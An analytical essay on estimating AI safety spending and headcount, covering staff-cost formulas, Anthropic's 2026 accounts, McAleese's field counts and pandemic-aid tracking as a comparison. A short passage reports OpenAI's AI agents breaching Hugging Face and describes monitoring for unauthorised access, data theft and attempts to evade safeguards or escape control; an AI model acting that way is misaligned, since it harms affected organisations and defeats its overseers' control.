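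Legally required reports may help in future. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. Anthropic has the same legal form. The article says such companies must issue an annual benefit report, with contents decided by the board, but Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, requires a report only every two years and only to shareholders. A board could include a safety budget, but it doesn't have to.

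Companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models become more dangerous. These documents are mainly useful for deciding which activities to count. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes sealed training environments, monitoring of models at work, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An estimate could reasonably include people working on any of these, even if their team doesn't have "safety" in its name.

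### The staff-cost method

The usual formula is:

**safety staff × average salary × multiplier for other costs + computing**

The estimator multiplies the number of safety staff, in full-time equivalents, by their average salary. They then apply a multiplier to cover payroll taxes, benefits, office space, travel and similar costs, and add computing separately. For example, ten researchers on $200,000 each, with a multiplier of 2, cost $4 million a year. If they also use $3 million of computing, the total is $7 million.

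The 2017 count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, needed no multiplier because its figure of $300,000 per researcher already included overheads and computing. It put Google DeepMind's technical safety group at 3–4 FTE at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, at 0.5–1.5. If 0.5–1.5 is the range for each of those two, the three groups had 4–7 FTE in total, which would cost $1.2–2.1 million a year. Actual spending in 2016 would have been lower, since most of DeepMind's group joined at the end of the year.

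The $300,000 was a loose guess, and probably too low. The same count lists seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, or $250,000 per fellow. Companies paid far higher salaries than nonprofits did, so each of their researchers probably cost well over $300,000, which is only a fifth more than MIRI's figure.

In 2023, the overview of AI safety funding (updated in January 2025) used the longer formula. Its compiler reasoned that taxes, insurance and retirement benefits add about 30 per cent to an employee's salary, before other expenses. Tax returns from two nonprofits showed total expenses of 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, so the compiler chose a multiplier of 2 as a rule of thumb. This gave an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, for the safety teams of OpenAI,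 Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture.

Two nonprofits are weak evidence for a multiplier. Using MIRI's ratio instead of 2 would have cut the estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would have raised it to about $53 million. Redwood's ratio is probably higher because of computing costs, since it runs experiments on AI models while MIRI mostly did mathematical work. If so, the multiplier already includes some computing costs, and adding computing separately counts part of them twice. The compiler still thought the result was probably too low, because companies like OpenAI spend far more on computing than Redwood does.

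Both estimates are now out of date because the teams have grown and pay has risen. The average Anthropic employee is now paid more than $300,000 every three months.

### How many people work on safety

A 2025 headcount put the whole field at about 1,100 FTE, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles, research agendas and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. The count included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability.

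Readers thought some of these figures were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were. The compiler agreed that they could be underestimates, because both companies had been growing quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time. If 200 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would contribute 20 FTE, half the number counted for Anthropic's whole team, and none of them would be listed on a team page.

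The Anthropic figure is also out of date. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Forty people would have been a little over 4 per cent of the 2024 staff. If the safety team had kept that share, it would have grown to about 225.

There is some reason to doubt that safety staffing kept pace. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that former employees say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. That would fit a falling share of safety staff, but their number can grow even as their share falls. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 40 to 225 people under the 2025 count's definition. The true number could be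 above 225 if the original 40 was too low.

Independent scorecards aren't enough to estimate a company's internal safety spending. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, grades companies on their safety practices, and a company can improve its grade without hiring anyone. The most useful evidence would be an annual company statement of its safety FTEs on a fixed date, with a written definition of who counts.

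### A calculation for Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts can replace the old guesses about pay. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, divides personnel costs of $1.711 billion for the third quarter of 2026 by about 5,300 employees, which gives over $322,000 each for the quarter, or about $1.29 million a year.

Most employees receive far less than that in cash. Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* explains that the total includes bonuses, benefits, employer contributions and about $1.1 billion in stock. The yearly cost per person is about $460,000 in cash and $830,000 in stock. Teknófilo also points out that the calculation uses headcount at the end of the quarter. Because the company was hiring throughout, the average headcount was lower and the true cost per person was higher, by about 6 per cent if hiring had been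 steady since the end of 2024.

The multiplier also needs adjusting, because personnel costs already include taxes and benefits, which are 30 per cent of salary in the 2023 model. A multiplier of 2 on salary therefore becomes about 1.5 on the cash part of personnel costs. The same conversion changes the two nonprofits' ratios to 1.2 and 2.5. Stock should be added after multiplying, because office rent and travel don't rise with the value of a researcher's shares.

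The company's own accounts can't provide a better multiplier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion, or 5.4 times personnel costs for the same six months. However, more than half of the operating costs were for computing, and the rest includes costs that a safety team doesn't cause. In 2025, for example, one legal settlement cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

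Suppose Anthropic has 100 safety staff, which is near the geometric midpoint of the bracket. Their cash cost is 100 × $460,000 × 1.5, or $69 million a year, and their stock adds $83 million, for a total of $152 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $17.9 billion annualized. If safety work used 1 per cent of that, which is purely an assumption, computing would add $179 million and bring the total to $331 million.

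The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Input | Low value | Estimate | High value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 40 | $240m | 225 | $521m |
| Stock per person | none | $248m | $830,000 (as above) | $331m |
| Multiplier | 1.2 | $317m | 2.5 | $377m |
| Safety's share of computing | 0.1% | $170m | 5% | $1,047m |

The computing input changes the estimate most, by nearly $900 million, and has the least evidence behind it. Team size has the second-largest effect. The multiplier, which was based on tax returns in the 2023 model, now has little effect.

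This is a good reason to publish staff costs separately and list computing in its own row, marked unknown. The 85 people that the 2025 headcount found at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would cost about $59 million a year in cash, or $129 million with stock, if all three companies pay like Anthropic. If the readers who objected were right that the real number was twice as high, these costs would double. At the 2017 figure of $300,000 per person, the same 85 people would cost only about $26 million.

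Whether to include stock depends on what the estimate is for. The cash figure is better for comparing with philanthropic grants, which pay for salaries and bills. The figure that includes stock is closer to what the company gives up to keep its researchers, and to the pay a nonprofit would have to compete with when hiring.

Stock-based pay also makes spending trends hard to interpret. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Part of that increase came from hiring and part from the company's rising value. An estimate that includes stock would therefore show safety spending rising even if the team and its work had stayed the same.

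The share sale makes this worse for the last quarter of 2026. Many employees hold stock awards that depended on the company listing, so Anthropic recorded no expense for the awards beforehand. If it had listed on 30 June, it would have booked $2.9 billion at once for past work. That is about $547,000 for each of 5,300 employees, so a team of 100 would appear to cost an extra $55 million in a single quarter. An estimator can avoid the jump by using cash costs for the trend or by spreading the stock expense over the years in which employees earned it.

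### Why computing breaks the method

The staff-cost method assumes that other costs rise roughly in line with pay. That was plausible for a nonprofit with a few computers, but Anthropic spent almost three times as much on computing as on personnel in the first half of 2026. Two researchers on the same salary can also use very different amounts of computing. One may analyse a small model on a handful of chips, while another has to retrain a large model many times to see whether a safety technique works.

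Assuming that safety gets a fixed share of the company's computing doesn't solve the problem, because most of that computing may have nothing to do with research. Anthropic's computing bill includes running Claude, its AI model, for paying customers. The bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. An estimator who assigned 1 per cent of the bill to safety in both periods would report that spending on safety computing had nearly quadrupled, but that increase would reflect only the growth of the total bill.

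Much of the computing also serves both safety and commercial purposes. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests during the same run that makes it more helpful to customers, and there is no correct way to split the cost of that run. An estimator can ask how much extra computing the safety part required, but only the company can answer, and even its engineers may have to guess.

OpenAI has given one such figure for extra computing. After its AI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, it expanded the monitoring of its most capable models. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the figure in August. The 20 per cent applies to the computing used by the monitored models, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, and not to everything OpenAI spends on computing.

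Converting OpenAI's percentage into dollars requires knowing how much computing the monitored models use. For a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, monitoring would cost an extra $200 million if the monitored models account for a tenth of that spending, and $1 billion if they account for half. Either amount would be larger than the staff cost in the Anthropic example.

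That base has probably grown since August. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal use with tool access. Applying August's 20 per cent to this wider group would be another guess, because checking a short customer conversation may take proportionally more or less computing than checking an agent that works for hours.

The monitoring is also hard to classify. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards. Catching a model that is trying to escape control fits the narrow definition of AI safety, but preventing ordinary data theft fits only the broad one, and the same system does both. Monitoring is also a running cost of using AI models, so estimates should list it separately from research into making future models safe. Otherwise a company that sells more of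 its product, and so has to monitor more, will seem to be doing more safety research.

Some of the largest costs of safety never appear as spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and OpenAI has paused training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay can cost a company revenue and customers, but the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Recording such delays as events, with dates and stated reasons, is better than adding an invented amount to the total.

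Companies may also want safety costs to look small to investors and large to critics. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. An estimate based only on what a company tells one of these audiences may therefore be misleading.

### Pledges and reassignments

Companies sometimes announce a share of computing or a number of staff for safety, which seems to be the information an estimator needs. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing it had secured so far, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team that was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

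OpenAI's promise is ambiguous. Suppose the company's chips could provide 1,000 units of computing a year in July 2023. The pledge could have meant 200 units in each of the four years, or 200 units in total, which is 50 a year. Either way, the amount was tied to what OpenAI had in 2023. If its capacity grew to 10,000 units a year by the end of the period, the team's share would be 2 per cent on the first reading and 0.5 per cent on the second. Taking 20 per cent of that year's computing bill would therefore overstate the pledge at least tenfold.

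In any case, OpenAI fell well short of its pledge. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Press reports that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, said it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Those sources are anonymous, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account. The pledge belongs in a table of commitments, with its dollar value left blank, and shouldn't count as spending in any year.

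The monitoring overhead announced in 2026 is also 20 per cent, but it doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, which was to fund one team's research, not to monitor models at work.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, nearly four times the size of the safety team in the 2025 headcount. At the rates used above, those engineers would cost about $104 million a year in cash. But Anthropic was already paying them, so reassigning them did not add to its payroll.

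How much of that work counts depends on the definition. Some of the security work may fit the narrow definition, because protecting a powerful model from theft can reduce catastrophic risk. Keeping a service running and protecting customers' data usually don't fit it. Without a breakdown of the 150, the narrow figure could be anywhere from zero to most of them. The broad figure would include the security work and perhaps some of the rest.

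How long the move lasts matters just as much. If all 150 engineers stay for a year, they provide 150 FTE of work across the three areas, or about 38 if they return to products after three months. An estimator who recorded 150 new safety staff in August would then have to record a loss of 150 in November, although Anthropic had neither hired nor dismissed anyone.

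## Counting people

The most cited figures for the size of the AI safety field come from two counts by Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 400 FTE, with 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a total of about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Both totals are useful as rough sizes but are much weaker evidence of growth, because the two lists cover different people and the yearly series behind the second count estimates past numbers from present-day staff numbers.

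### A list of organisations

McAleese lists every organisation he can find, guesses how many FTE each has, and adds them up. In 2025 he searched with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and writes up its findings, and then visited the organisations' websites. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, also gave him data. He guessed the staff numbers intuitively, as already described for the company teams. In 2022 he had also asked people at some of the organisations, and had counted the people who wrote Google DeepMind's safety papers.

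The rows of the 2022 list add up to 363 people, which McAleese rounded up to 400. His low and high estimates for the rows add up to 140 and 761. That range is wider than errors in the individual rows justify, because adding all the low estimates assumes that every guess was too high at once. It also doesn't account for organisations missing from the list. The 2025 count has no ranges. If its rows were as uncertain as the earlier ones, adding them the same way would give a range of roughly 425 to 2,300 people.

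One mistake in the 2025 list illustrates how rough its estimates are. The first version included Apart Research, which runs short research projects for newcomers, twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. A reader asked if the larger number was meant to include volunteers. McAleese replied that it was an error, and the revised list has one row for Apart, with a new estimate of 30 FTE. The total for active technical organisations went from 620 to 604.

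### Where the extra people came from

Matching the two technical lists row by row shows how much of the increase reflects hiring.

| Group | 2022 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 |
| Independent researchers, students and others | 80 | no separate row |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but weren't on that year's technical list | not counted | 143 |
| Organisations founded from 2023 to 2025 | none | 238 |
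| Total | 277 | 604 |

Headcount at the organisations named in 2022 grew by only 13 per cent in three years, counting those that closed as zero. Without Anthropic and Apart, it fell slightly. Some of that fall may not be real. The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley dropped from 25 to 10, but a researcher there said the 2025 figure should have been about 18.

The largest group, 238 people, works at organisations that didn't exist in 2022. Of these, 50 work at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and 29 at Goodfire, an interpretability company. This is real growth in the number of places to work, although some of the staff will have moved from older organisations on the list.

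The 143 people in the third row mostly reflect better coverage rather than growth. They belong to twenty organisations and research groups that the 2025 list dates to 2022 or earlier, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety and MATS itself. If all twenty were the same size in 2022 as in 2025, and none of their members were among the 80 "others", the 2022 total should have been 420. Technical staff would then have grown by 13 per cent a year, compared with 30 per cent from the unadjusted 277. The missing row for independents has the opposite effect, making growth look slower, because anybody working alone in 2025 was probably not counted.

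The non-technical total has a bigger problem with scope. It rose from 100 to 500, or 71 per cent a year. The 2022 count covered researchers and used the narrow definition, which explicitly left out near-term problems such as bias. The later count includes campaigners (20 at Pause AI), the whole estimated AI staff of a regulator (50 at the European AI Office) and institutes with a much wider remit, such as AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 each).

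Even a single institute can appear to grow because of a change in who is counted. In 2022, McAleese lowered his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge from 10 people to 4 after readers objected. In 2025 he put it at 25. Someone who works there replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. That would be about 6 people, so the relevant staff may have grown by 2 rather than 21.

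### Back-projection

To extend counts at two dates into a curve from 2010 to 2025, McAleese needed figures for the years between and before them, but he had no records for most of those years. He therefore assumed that each organisation had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025. This method, called back-projection, is least accurate for organisations that began small or took up safety late.

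*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, published in February 2017, gives independent figures for a few groups at the end of 2016. The table compares these with the 2025 rule and with the rule McAleese used in 2022, under which an organisation starts with about one person and grows by the same number each year.

| Safety researchers in 2016 | Estimated at the time | Steady growth from one person | 2025 staff in every year |
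|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3–4 | 13 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 0.5–1.5 | 1 | 15 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 10.5–12.5 | 21 | 55 |

The 2025 rule overstates the three groups' headcount about fivefold. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The older rule is much closer, and its only large error is for DeepMind, which hired most of its safety researchers at the end of 2016.

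A reader who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research then, but the new series showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested going back to assuming steady growth from one person, though he added that this would be wrong for organisations that grow fast and then level off.

Neither rule can show an organisation shrinking. OpenAI had 20 technical safety researchers in the 2022 list and has 15 in the 2025 one, but the series shows 15 in every year from 2016, so it does not reflect OpenAI's dissolution of its Superalignment team in 2024. The series can fall only when an organisation closes, and then it falls too abruptly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes from 10 technical staff to none in 2024, although it had switched from one kind of work to another and appears in the non-technical list from the same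 year with 5 people.

Updating an organization's headcount also changes the estimates for earlier years. The 2025 list counts 15 people at Open Philanthropy and dates its work to 2017. Manifund has since estimated that the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has 75 FTE on AI safety. Entering 75 in the list would add 60 people to the total for 2025 and for each of the eight years before it.

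### Growth rates, flattening and revisions

Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is 40 per cent a year, and growth from 300 to 600 technical staff is 26 per cent. The curve that McAleese fitted to the technical series grows by 21 per cent a year, and the difference comes from back-projection. The series counts 108 people in 2016 at organisations founded by then, and growth from 108 to 604 over nine years is 21 per cent a year. Replacing only the 2016 figures for DeepMind and OpenAI with figures from that time lowers 108 to about 68 and raises the growth rate to 28 per cent.

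The series grows even more slowly in the most recent years, by only 16 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, because its 2022 figure is 386 technical staff, well above the 300 McAleese estimated that year. Someone citing McAleese's work could therefore put annual growth in technical staff at 16, 21 or 26 per cent.

The series also appears to flatten in 2025, and one reader thought it looked more like an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese attributed this to having made the count in September, before the year's last organisations had started. That can explain only part of the flattening, because the list has fifteen technical organisations founded in 2024 and five founded in 2025, and five in nine months is about seven a year. New organisations also take time to get noticed, so the count for the latest year will nearly always look low.

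Most of the flattening, though, comes from the rule. If Anthropic hires ten safety researchers in 2025, the rule adds ten to every year since 2021, so the curve is no steeper at the end. Only organisations founded in 2025 can lift that year above the one before, and they had just 24 people. A fast-growing field would look flat in its latest year if established organisations did the hiring.

Estimates for past years have tended to rise with each new version. McAleese's earlier model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the later one gave more than 100. A reader suggested that this happens because each new count adds people who had already been working in the field for years. The reader estimated that, if the pattern continued, the true number was 50 to 100 per cent above the current count, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025.

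That correction is probably too large. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, but had also dropped the assumption of steady growth, which alone raised the estimate for every early year. The new rule by itself adds 17 people to DeepMind's 2016 count. The revisions suggest an undercount, but its size won't be clear until someone recalculates the old list under the new rule.

Forecasts from the earlier figures have also been too low. In early 2024, in a reply to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese applied 28 per cent annual growth to the 400 figure for a year and a half and got about 580. Extending this to September 2025 gives about 840, which is 260 fewer than his next count. The 28 per cent rate covered only technical researchers, and he suspected at the time that academia was growing faster than the new nonprofits.

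### Who the list leaves out

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI made the more basic objection that the list counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Some employees of these organisations do other things, but many more people work on safety elsewhere, especially in universities. McAleese accepted this and said he was using the first number as a proxy for the second. He gave the example of an academic who divides their time between new alignment methods and ordinary model testing, and who would not be counted at all. He said he might add an "other" category, which the 2022 count already had.

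The same reader thought that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe themselves as AI safety institutes. The two lists have five clearly Chinese entries, with a total of 45 people, or 4 per cent of the headcount. The Emerging Technology Observatory's broader count of safety articles includes 57 Chinese-authored articles for every 100 American ones. The ratio for specialist staff may be different, but a gap this large is probably partly due to searching in English.

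Another reader questioned why the non-technical list included DeepMind but not other leading companies. McAleese agreed to add more, and the revised version has 49 organisations, up from 45. The total rose by only 11, to 500. The objections about academia and China could change the total by hundreds, but he has not yet tried to quantify them.

### Other headcounts

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. The main alternatives are older, broader or cover only part of the field.

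| Date | Who was counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022, several people | Full-time technical researchers | 50 to 200 |
| Late 2022, McAleese | Full-time equivalent researchers | 400 |
| December 2022, 80,000 Hours | Direct work on existential risk from AI | 400 (200–1,000) |
| Same | People in supporting roles | 800 |
| Early 2024, McAleese | Extrapolation from 2022 | 580 |
| September 2025, McAleese | Staff of AI safety organisations | 1,100 |

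The two estimates of 400 are not independent, because 80,000 Hours averaged three methods, one of which was McAleese's list. The others used a public database of people in the field and an estimate that included a fraction of academic computer science. For technical research alone, the three methods gave 267, 196 and 580 people. The academic fraction made the largest difference, as it does in estimates of funding. 80,000 Hours had published a figure of 300 until that month, so a chart of its published figures would show growth of a third within weeks. It attributed the increase to better estimation and said the number of researchers had not changed notably.

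Its figure for supporting roles, such as operations and management, is hardly more than a guess, with a range from 2 to 2,357. Later lists count some of these people together with researchers. MATS and Constellation, which runs a shared research office, account for 38 of the 604 technical FTE in 2025, though much of their work is training and hosting other people.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* now refers to "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI, including people using AI to seize extreme power and loss of control over AI systems. This figure is compatible with growth since 2022 but doesn't show any, because the scope has widened. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

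Another approach is to count people by research topic instead of by employer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives ranges for some topics, such as 10–50 FTE for removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. It estimates over 500 "in some sense" for improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs. That topic alone has almost as many people as McAleese's entire technical list, because it includes the teams at most AI companies that turn a raw model into a usable product. These teams make models more saleable as well as more obedient, so the narrow definition would exclude most of the 500.

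Counting by topic finds people that a list of organisations misses, but someone who works on three topics can be counted three times. The review's entries also took only about two hours each to compile, so its ranges are best used to tell large topics from tiny ones.

### Indirect signs of growth

These weaknesses make it useful to check other evidence of whether more people are doing the work. Each available indicator measures something slightly different from the number of staff, and most grew faster.

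Research papers give their authors' names and employers, so they can be used to find people the lists miss. One project used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It found 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, a fifteenfold rise while the technical headcount doubled. It then searched the papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The search misses perhaps a tenth of the links, but most people writing recent safety papers still seem to work in places that McAleese's list wouldn't cover.

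That supports the objection about academia, but it doesn't give a better headcount, because an author may have spent little of the year on safety. An estimator would need to ask a sample of authors how they divide their time, and to remove anyone already counted at a listed organisation. In 2022 a reader pointed out that about half of the leading authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, had already been counted under their employers. McAleese then checked the names one by one.

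Google Scholar lets academics choose labels for their own profiles. McAleese found 45 people with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, growth of at least 88 per cent a year. He treats this as evidence that the field has grown, and it probably is. But adding a label takes a few seconds, and a law professor who already studies technology can do it without changing their research. Few people are likely to remove the label when they leave the field, so the count can rise with interest but would barely fall if interest declined.

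Applications to training programmes have grown faster than the number of working researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by a member of the MATS team, reports that applications to become a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to become a mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply fellowship applications by almost six and roughly double the number of researchers. According to discussion of the post, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025 (about 7 per cent of those who finished every stage).

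Application totals indicate how many people want to enter the field, but they count people who apply to several programmes more than once. The kind of people applying may also have changed. One critic claimed that half of recent MATS participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who attended both an early and a recent cohort had met a few people who weren't particularly concerned about this risk, but thought most were very concerned. If the critic were right, some of the growth in participants would belong only in the broad count.

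Graduates of research training programmes are closer to actual staff, but their numbers also need converting before they can be compared with headcount. Programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the 2025 headcount. If the average programme lasts three months, participants contribute 500 to 625 FTE during their training. The number who then find jobs matters more. MATS says that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. Applying that rate to every programme would add at least 1,600 people in a year, but MATS is one of the most selective, so the overall rate may be lower. An organisation-based count for 2027 could test whether the field absorbed close to 1,600 people.

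Job advertisements provide a long record. CSET trained a classifier to find AI development jobs among American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and it identified about 1.6 million. A similar search for safety jobs would be difficult because they are so rare. If a classifier wrongly labelled one in a thousand of those 1.6 million postings as safety work, it would produce 1,600 false positives, which is more than McAleese's estimate of the number of people in the whole field. Searching only the job pages of known safety employers would avoid this problem, but would again miss employers that aren't on the list. A count of advertisements would also include vacancies that nobody fills and miss people hired through a fellowship or a personal contact.

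Surveys could improve headcount estimates more than the other methods could, if they went to employers as well as individuals. According to one figure for 2021, 450 of about 2,000 highly engaged members of the effective altruism community worked on AI safety. Most estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers at the time were several times smaller. Much of that gap may come from part-time work and supporting roles, because asking whether someone "works on AI safety" doesn't separate these from full-time technical research.

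A short survey of the hundred or so organisations on the lists could collect FTE on 1 January of each year since 2020, divided into research, policy and support. Employers know when their staff joined, so one round of answers would replace most of the back-projection. Employers may be less sure which former employees worked on safety, and closed organisations won't reply, so figures for the earliest years would still be partly estimated.

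### When AI agents do some of the research

Headcount is an imperfect measure of effort, since ten experienced researchers can get more done than ten beginners. It becomes less accurate as AI agents take over tasks such as writing code, running experiments and reading papers. Arb Research lists safety staff as a share of the workforce at five large AI companies, all below 5 per cent, and labels the row "Not counting the AIs". It also reports that one company's leaders expected fully automated AI research by mid-2027.

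Suppose a hypothetical team of ten spends $500,000 a year on computing. It starts using AI agents, raises that spending to $5 million and completes three times as many experiments, but its headcount is still ten. If two people then leave and the agents cover their work, headcount falls by a fifth while output stays the same or rises. Someone counting only staff would report a decline in effort, even though spending had risen steeply.

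Counting agents as if they were people wouldn't solve this. An agent may take an hour to write code that would take a person a week, but a researcher may then need two days to find its mistakes. That saves about three working days out of five, and the saving will vary by task and model. One person can also run a hundred copies of an agent one day and none the next. Any conversion rate between agents and FTE would have to change so often that a trend in the combined number would mostly reflect changes in the rate.

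Estimates should list AI agents separately from FTEs, recording how much computing the agents used for safety research and, where possible, how many hours people spent directing and checking them. The FTE figure would then keep its ordinary meaning, so it would still show how many people can supervise the work and how many would have to look for other jobs if funding stopped.

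## How pandemic preparedness spending is tracked

People who track pandemic preparedness spending have standard codes for aid projects and written rules for removing duplicates, both of which AI safety estimators lack. They still have no agreed total, because each tracking system covers different spending and uses its own definition of preparedness.

### Purpose codes

Most of the raw data on aid come from donors. The main donor governments must report their projects to the Creditor Reporting System, a database at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Development banks, United Nations agencies and some foundations also report to it. The donor gives each project a five-digit purpose code that shows what the money is meant to achieve, such as 12250 for infectious disease control or 12262 for malaria control.

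The first three digits of each standard code show its wider group, so researchers can add up health aid by choosing which groups to include. *Hidden trend in health financing*, by the anti-poverty campaign ONE, counts groups 120 to 123, which cover health, and group 130, which covers population policy and reproductive health. Leaving out group 130 would remove a large amount of HIV funding, because the code for HIV control is 13040.

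None of the codes is specific to pandemic preparedness. The World Health Organization (WHO) and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response architecture, financing needs, gaps and mechanisms* (2022) acknowledges this and suggests using infectious disease control as a stand-in. Donors gave $12 billion for infectious disease control in 2019, but that includes HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes. The 2019 total is nearly twice what the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) counts as preparedness aid for all of 1990 to 2021.

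Adding a code helps only if donors use it consistently. The OECD created one for COVID-19 control in 2020, but donors could also mark a project as COVID-related with a keyword. A count based on only one of these labels would miss some projects, so ONE also searches the keyword field for "covid".

### The series that starts in 1990

IHME estimates all development assistance for health, then divides it by subject. Its researchers start with the OECD database and add agencies' accounts, annual reports and budgets. According to IHME's *Standalone Methods Annex* (2024), they also collect the tax forms of American charities and foundations, as someone estimating AI safety grants might.

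Trackers such as the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) follow money from its source, such as a government, through a channel, such as a vaccine fund, to the country that receives it. To avoid double counting, IHME compares what each intermediary received with what it paid out and counts each transfer once. AI safety estimators could do the same if regranting organisations listed the source and date of their income.

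The researchers search project titles and descriptions for keywords to divide the total by subject. When a project has no description, they put its money in an "unallocable" category. This is better than guessing, and an AI safety estimate could do the same for grants described only as "general support".

Estimates for the latest years are the least certain. When IHME published its figures for 1990–2023 in May 2024, it had payment records from most channels only up to 2021 or 2022. It used budgets and commitments to estimate the missing years, and didn't break down the 2023 total by recipient country. IHME's *Methods Annex*, an older edition, warns that such preliminary figures may include some double counting because records of transfers between agencies are also missing.

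IHME now publishes estimates even sooner. By August 2025, Think Global Health (2025) was reporting IHME's estimate that health aid had fallen by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025. At a launch event, recorded in CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*, the presenter said the team had struggled to keep up with political changes. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) also came out early, in June of the year it covers. These early figures are useful warnings, but they are forecasts, and a chart should mark them differently from recorded payments.

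Figures for past years also change, because each new edition restates the whole series in more recent prices. The older annex uses 2011 dollars, the 2024 one uses 2022 dollars and the 2025 report uses 2023 dollars. If prices rose by 30 per cent between two base years, $100 million in the older edition would become $130 million in the newer one without any extra aid. Taking both years from the same edition avoids counting this increase as growth.

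### Georgetown's tracker

Georgetown University's Global Health Security Tracking site covered a narrower subject in more detail. It launched in 2017 with grants from the Skoll Foundation and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The site covers payments from 2014 to 2022, and its team last updated the data in December 2022 (GHS Tracking, *Technical Appendix*, 2024). The data therefore can't show whether preparedness funding fell after the COVID-19 emergency ended.

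Much of its data came from the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a voluntary registry with about a million projects from more than 600 organisations. The team took everything WHO had published there, projects in twenty sectors identified by purpose code, and any project it recognised as an outbreak response. The sectors included veterinary services because many new diseases come from animals.

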